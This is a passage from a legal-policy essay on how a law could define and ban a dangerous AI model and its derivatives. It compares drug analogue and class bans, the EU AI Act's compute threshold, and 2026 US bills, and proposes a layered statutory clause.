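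However, threatening people who don't know they have M gives them no reason to delete it. Of the 28,000 remaining copies, 20,000 belong to people who never received a notice. The other 8,000 belong to people who received one and kept M anyway. A knowledge requirement would not protect them once prosecutors could prove they had read the notice. Holders who fear prosecution may also hide a suspicious model instead of reporting it. Excusing holders from punishment doesn't make their copies legal, so the government can still order them deleted.

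Strict liability gives people a reason to check a model before downloading it, but this is useful only if they can check. A small fine for failing to look up a hash would be easier to defend than a prison sentence for failing to discover that one-fifth of D came from M.

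## Definitions that combine several tests

A drafter could combine several tests in one definition, so that each covers models the others miss. Most holders can't run a capability test, which is the only test that can cover every dangerous successor of M. Anyone can check a hash list, but it covers only A. Drug laws have combined tests since the 1980s, because a chemist can alter a banned drug slightly and sell the result as a legal one.

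### From listed drugs to banned classes

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Adding a drug takes a scientific review and a formal rule, and chemists could sell altered versions in the meantime. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general schedule a drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard, but officials still had to find each new drug first.

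The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and meets two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the structural test always applies, but most courts have required it. Without that test, even concentrated caffeine might count as an analogue of a listed stimulant.

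In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over AET, a drug that prosecutors considered an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. Expert chemists disagreed about whether the structures were substantially similar, and had no agreed method for deciding. The judge held that the act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET, because ordinary people could hardly be expected to answer a question that divided chemists. The government put AET on Schedule I the following year.

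Most other courts have upheld the act, and the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge in *McFadden*, partly because sellers must know what they are selling. But each jury decides for itself whether a drug is an analogue, so one conviction doesn't settle the question for the next seller.

Congress replaced the comparison with a description of chemical structure for variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently put "fentanyl-related substances" on Schedule I, where the government had kept them under temporary rules since 2018. The definition names five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as attaching certain chemical groups to one of its rings. Any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes is illegal, unless it is exempt or already on another schedule. A chemist can check whether a substance meets the definition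 from its structure alone. The attorney general may publish a list of known substances in the class, but a substance that meets the definition is illegal even if it isn't listed.

This class covers thousands of possible molecules, and nobody has tested most of them. Critics objected that some might be inert, or might even block opioids as overdose treatments do. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a class ban with a quick way to remove substances that turned out to have little potential for abuse. The 2025 act has no such procedure, although it makes research on Schedule I drugs easier.

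### The UK's ban by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and left drugs that were already controlled to the older law. The act bans making, supplying and importing the substances it covers, but possessing them for personal use is an offence only in prisons and similar institutions.

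The Home Office evaluated the act in 2018. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the substances, and use had fallen among adults in general. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The Home Office could not attribute all the changes to the act, partly because the government had also banned a large group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older drug law in December 2016.

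The definition is short, but proving the effect was difficult. Before the act passed, the government's drug advisers warned that laboratory tests on cells could not conclusively show what a substance did to people. There was also a dispute over whether the act covered "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen the blood vessels. The advisers concluded in 2016 that it did not, because poppers affected the brain only indirectly, and the government agreed. Two years later, in *R v Rochester*, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough, which put the legality of poppers in doubt again.

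### Where the comparison with models fails

An analogue act for models would ban anything that had both M's weights and M's dangerous skill. It would cover A and B, and would cover C and D if they kept the skill, but not E, F or G. A class ban like the HALT Fentanyl Act would name the ways of altering M, such as quantizing, fine-tuning and merging, and cover A to D whether or not they were dangerous. A ban like the UK's would cover all seven if they had the skill.

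Structural similarity predicts danger better in drugs than in models. Every molecule of fentanyl has the same structure, and a laboratory can identify it from a sample without knowing who made it. Chemists also know roughly which parts of the molecule produce its effect, so Congress could describe the changes likely to preserve that effect. Nobody can similarly identify which of M's weights produce its laboratory skill.

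A definition based on descent relies instead on a model's history, which an examiner can usually establish for B, C and D by comparing their weights with M's. This is more objective than asking a jury whether two molecules look alike. But the law would treat two equally capable models differently because of who made them and how, whereas fentanyl is illegal however a chemist makes it.

The UK's results also apply only partly to models. Customers run out of a drug after shops stop selling it, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep using and copying it after a hosting site removes it. Closing the open market could still reduce casual use, as it did with drugs, because most people download models from a few popular sites.

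### The EU's presumption and power of designation

The EU's AI Act already combines a numerical test with a judgement about capability, though it uses them to impose duties on providers, not to ban models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts, so F's maker would have to notify the Commission before training F.

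A provider rebutting the presumption must call it "manifestly" into question, and the Commission considers how far the model is above the threshold. M is at thirty times the threshold, so its provider would find this hard. If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of its decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons.

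The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the act lists the factors to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users. The EU could use this power to cover a version of G that took only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

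A provider has the extra duties as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but if the Commission designates the model for its capabilities, the duties start only when the provider is told of the decision. This distinction would also make sense for a ban, because a developer can count operations in advance but can't predict an official's judgement.

Other parts of the scheme would need changing. A provider has to wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess a designation, and must then offer new reasons. The wait is tolerable when designation leads to extra safety work, but a company that had to stop using a model could go out of business in that time. Counting business users also makes little sense when one person with G could do great harm.

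### The definitions in the 2026 US bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would make it a crime for an ordinary person to possess a model merely because it resembled another.

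The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model, available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

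C is therefore a frontier model if M's training counts towards its total. C's maker is less clearly a "frontier developer", meaning someone who trained or began training such a model with the required compute, because it supplied only 1% of that compute. The distinction matters less for small firms because the heavier duties start only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office.

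The July definition has no clause on student models or on models with equivalent abilities. E falls far below 10²⁶ operations even counting the compute used to generate its training text, and G is covered only if its own training exceeds that threshold. The bill describes dangerous abilities in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes helping someone develop a biological weapon in a way that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But that definition applies only to frontier models. A version of G trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could pose this risk and still fall outside the bill.

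The wording on modifications is also awkward. A model's compute total includes compute used for any "other substantial modification", but the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed. Its example is releasing the weights, which takes no training compute. The regulator would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications and might be able to fix this, but a court would be reluctant to let it do so in a criminal case.

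The regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Under the bill, it must choose the level that best covers dangerous models and consider improvements in training methods, even though those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. It would have to review the threshold at least every two years. If the compute needed for M's abilities fell sixfold a year, it would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, a twelfth of the threshold, and any change the regulator made in its review would widen that gap.

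The other two proposals give officials more say over individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

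If each release needs approval, officials can examine what F or G does without deciding whether it is really M again. This works for a company that wants to sell its model openly, but it does little about somebody who uploads C anonymously or the people who download it.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would punish violations with civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

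Earlier bills differed on who could change a definition. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to a summary from the California Legislature. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill under which the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The EU falls between the two, since the Commission can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Requiring a vote in Congress limits what officials can do on their own, but better training methods could make the definition useless before Congress acts.

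### A layered clause

A ban on M could borrow from all of these. Suppose the legislature names the forbidden ability in the statute, as expert help with the dangerous laboratory work, and sets the level at 50% on the 200-task test, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that level. The clause might then read:

> No person may knowingly hold, share or run a prohibited model. A prohibited model is:
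>
> 1. M, or any other model on the regulator's published list;
> 2. a model that inherits weights from a listed model, unless the regulator has certified that it lacks the ability;
> 3. a student whose developer knowingly trained it on more than one billion tokens that a listed model wrote, graded or selected, if an examiner finds the ability in it; or
> 4. any other model that the regulator designates because an examiner found the ability in it, starting 60 days after the regulator publishes the finding.

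The statute should follow *Staples* and define "knowingly" as knowing the fact that brings the model under the clause, such as the model's descent from M or the published finding against it.

The holder bears the burden of proof in the second line, and the government bears it in the third. The developer of a student model above the token limit would have to submit it for examination before using or sharing it, and failing to do so would be a separate offence.

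Generating one billion tokens from M would cost about $5,600 at the chip prices used earlier. That is less text than DeepSeek probably took from Claude, so the limit would cover deliberate distillation on that scale. It would not cover a developer whose web data happened to include 25 billion tokens from M, because that developer didn't know which pages M had written. Someone who trained a model on 500 of M's worked solutions would use only 2.5 million tokens and would not have to submit the model. But the regulator could still examine it and, if it were dangerous, designate it under the fourth line.

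If an examiner finds the ability in a student or designated model, the regulator lists that model along with the hashes of its known files. The second and third lines then apply to models made from the listed model.

The table shows the results of applying each test separately and then the whole clause. The compute test bans possession of models whose cumulative compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and the purpose test covers models made or adapted for the dangerous work.

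| Successor | File | Descent | Design | Compute | Capability | Purpose | Layered clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, exact copy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, as a listed model |
| B, quantized copy | no | yes | yes | yes | probably | no | yes, unless certified |
| C, fine-tune | no | yes | yes | yes | if it kept the skill | if tuned for the skill | yes, unless certified |
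| D, merge | no | yes | yes | if M's compute counts in full | too close to call | if merged for the skill | yes, unless certified |
| E, distilled student | no | only if outputs count | no | no | if it learned the skill | if trained for the skill | if an examiner finds the skill |
| F, new run of the recipe | no | no | yes | yes | almost certainly | if its maker wanted the skill | 60 days after a published finding |
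| G, different design | no | no | no | only above 10²⁶ | yes | if its maker wanted the skill | 60 days after a published finding |

D is the most contested case. Its score of 54% is too close to the line for an examiner to find that it has the ability. D is still illegal under the layered clause, because it inherits weights from M and its holder can't show that the skill is gone. An unrelated model with the same score would be legal. The clause is stricter with D because a little fine-tuning might bring M's skill back, and because people could otherwise make M legal by diluting it until its score fell just below the line. This looks unfair to the hobbyist who downloaded D for its dialogue, though the knowledge requirement protects them from punishment in the meantime.

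The "yes" for F under design assumes that the statute describes M's architecture rather than its recipe, since F's maker may have had to repair the recipe during training. The layered clause omits design because design is so easy to change.

This leaves F legal until an examiner tests it and the notice period ends, even if its maker set out to reproduce M. A legislature could close most of this gap by copying the EU's duty to notify before a large training run, which would cover F because training it takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The legislature could also make it an offence to knowingly rerun a listed model's training recipe at full scale.

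G is harder to stop early because its training may be too small to trigger a notification. Sixty days is a long time if G is on a public download site. The regulator could halt distribution as soon as an examiner finds the ability, and ban possession only after the notice period. American drug law has a similar emergency procedure that requires officials to give 30 days' notice before temporarily scheduling a drug.

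### Complexity, delegated power and abuse

The clause is complicated, but people who make models would do most of the work of complying with it. An ordinary holder would mainly have to check the published list and heed any warning about where a model came from. Makers would need to know which models they started from and which datasets they used. A company would need a lawyer to consider all four lines before it released a fine-tune, and small developers might give up on anything with an uncertain history.

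Certification would be very expensive if examiners tried hard to restore the missing skill. Fine-tuning with as much compute as C's maker used would cost about $4.2 million at the earlier chip prices, and fine-tuning an unrelated model the same way for comparison would double the cost. Most applications would have to rely on a smaller test, which would miss some hidden abilities.

If the agency were short of staff, harmless descendants of M would stay illegal while their holders waited for certificates, and dangerous models like G would stay legal because nobody had examined them. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that a proposed requirement for testing before release would be only as strong as the evaluating agency's capacity, since developers could go ahead if the government's evaluators missed their deadline.

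Leaving definitions to a regulator can also delay a law for years. The institute's example is a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A statute that named the ability but left the test, the score and the procedure for later could be delayed in the same way. The legislature could avoid this by putting a first version of each in the statute and letting the regulator revise them.

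Letting an official decide what is criminal raises a constitutional question in the United States, because Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without guidance. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to schedule drugs temporarily. The defendants had been convicted of making "Euphoria", a stimulant on the temporary list. The court held that Congress had set meaningful limits, because the attorney general had to find an imminent hazard, consider specified evidence about abuse and public health, and publish a notice. Under this reasoning, a power to designate prohibited models would have a good chance of being upheld if the statute named the ability that justified a ban and the level the model had to reach, but a much weaker chance if an official could ban any model he or she considered "dangerous".

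Officials could still abuse a narrow power. They might examine the models of a company the government dislikes and ignore similar ones from a favoured company, or keep revising the test until a particular model failed. Companies that sell access to closed models could ask the regulator to examine competitors' free models. Because the tasks would be secret, the owner of a designated model could not easily show the result was wrong.

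The EU's draft decisions, access to the file and written reasons would help, but a criminal ban needs stronger protection. A laboratory independent of the regulator could repeat the examination before any designation took effect. A judge could review the secret tasks in private with an expert for the owner. Designations could expire after two years unless a new examination confirmed them, much as a temporary drug listing expires unless the government extends it or makes it permanent. A dangerous model might then become legal because an underfunded regulator missed the deadline, so the law would have to fund the new examinations.
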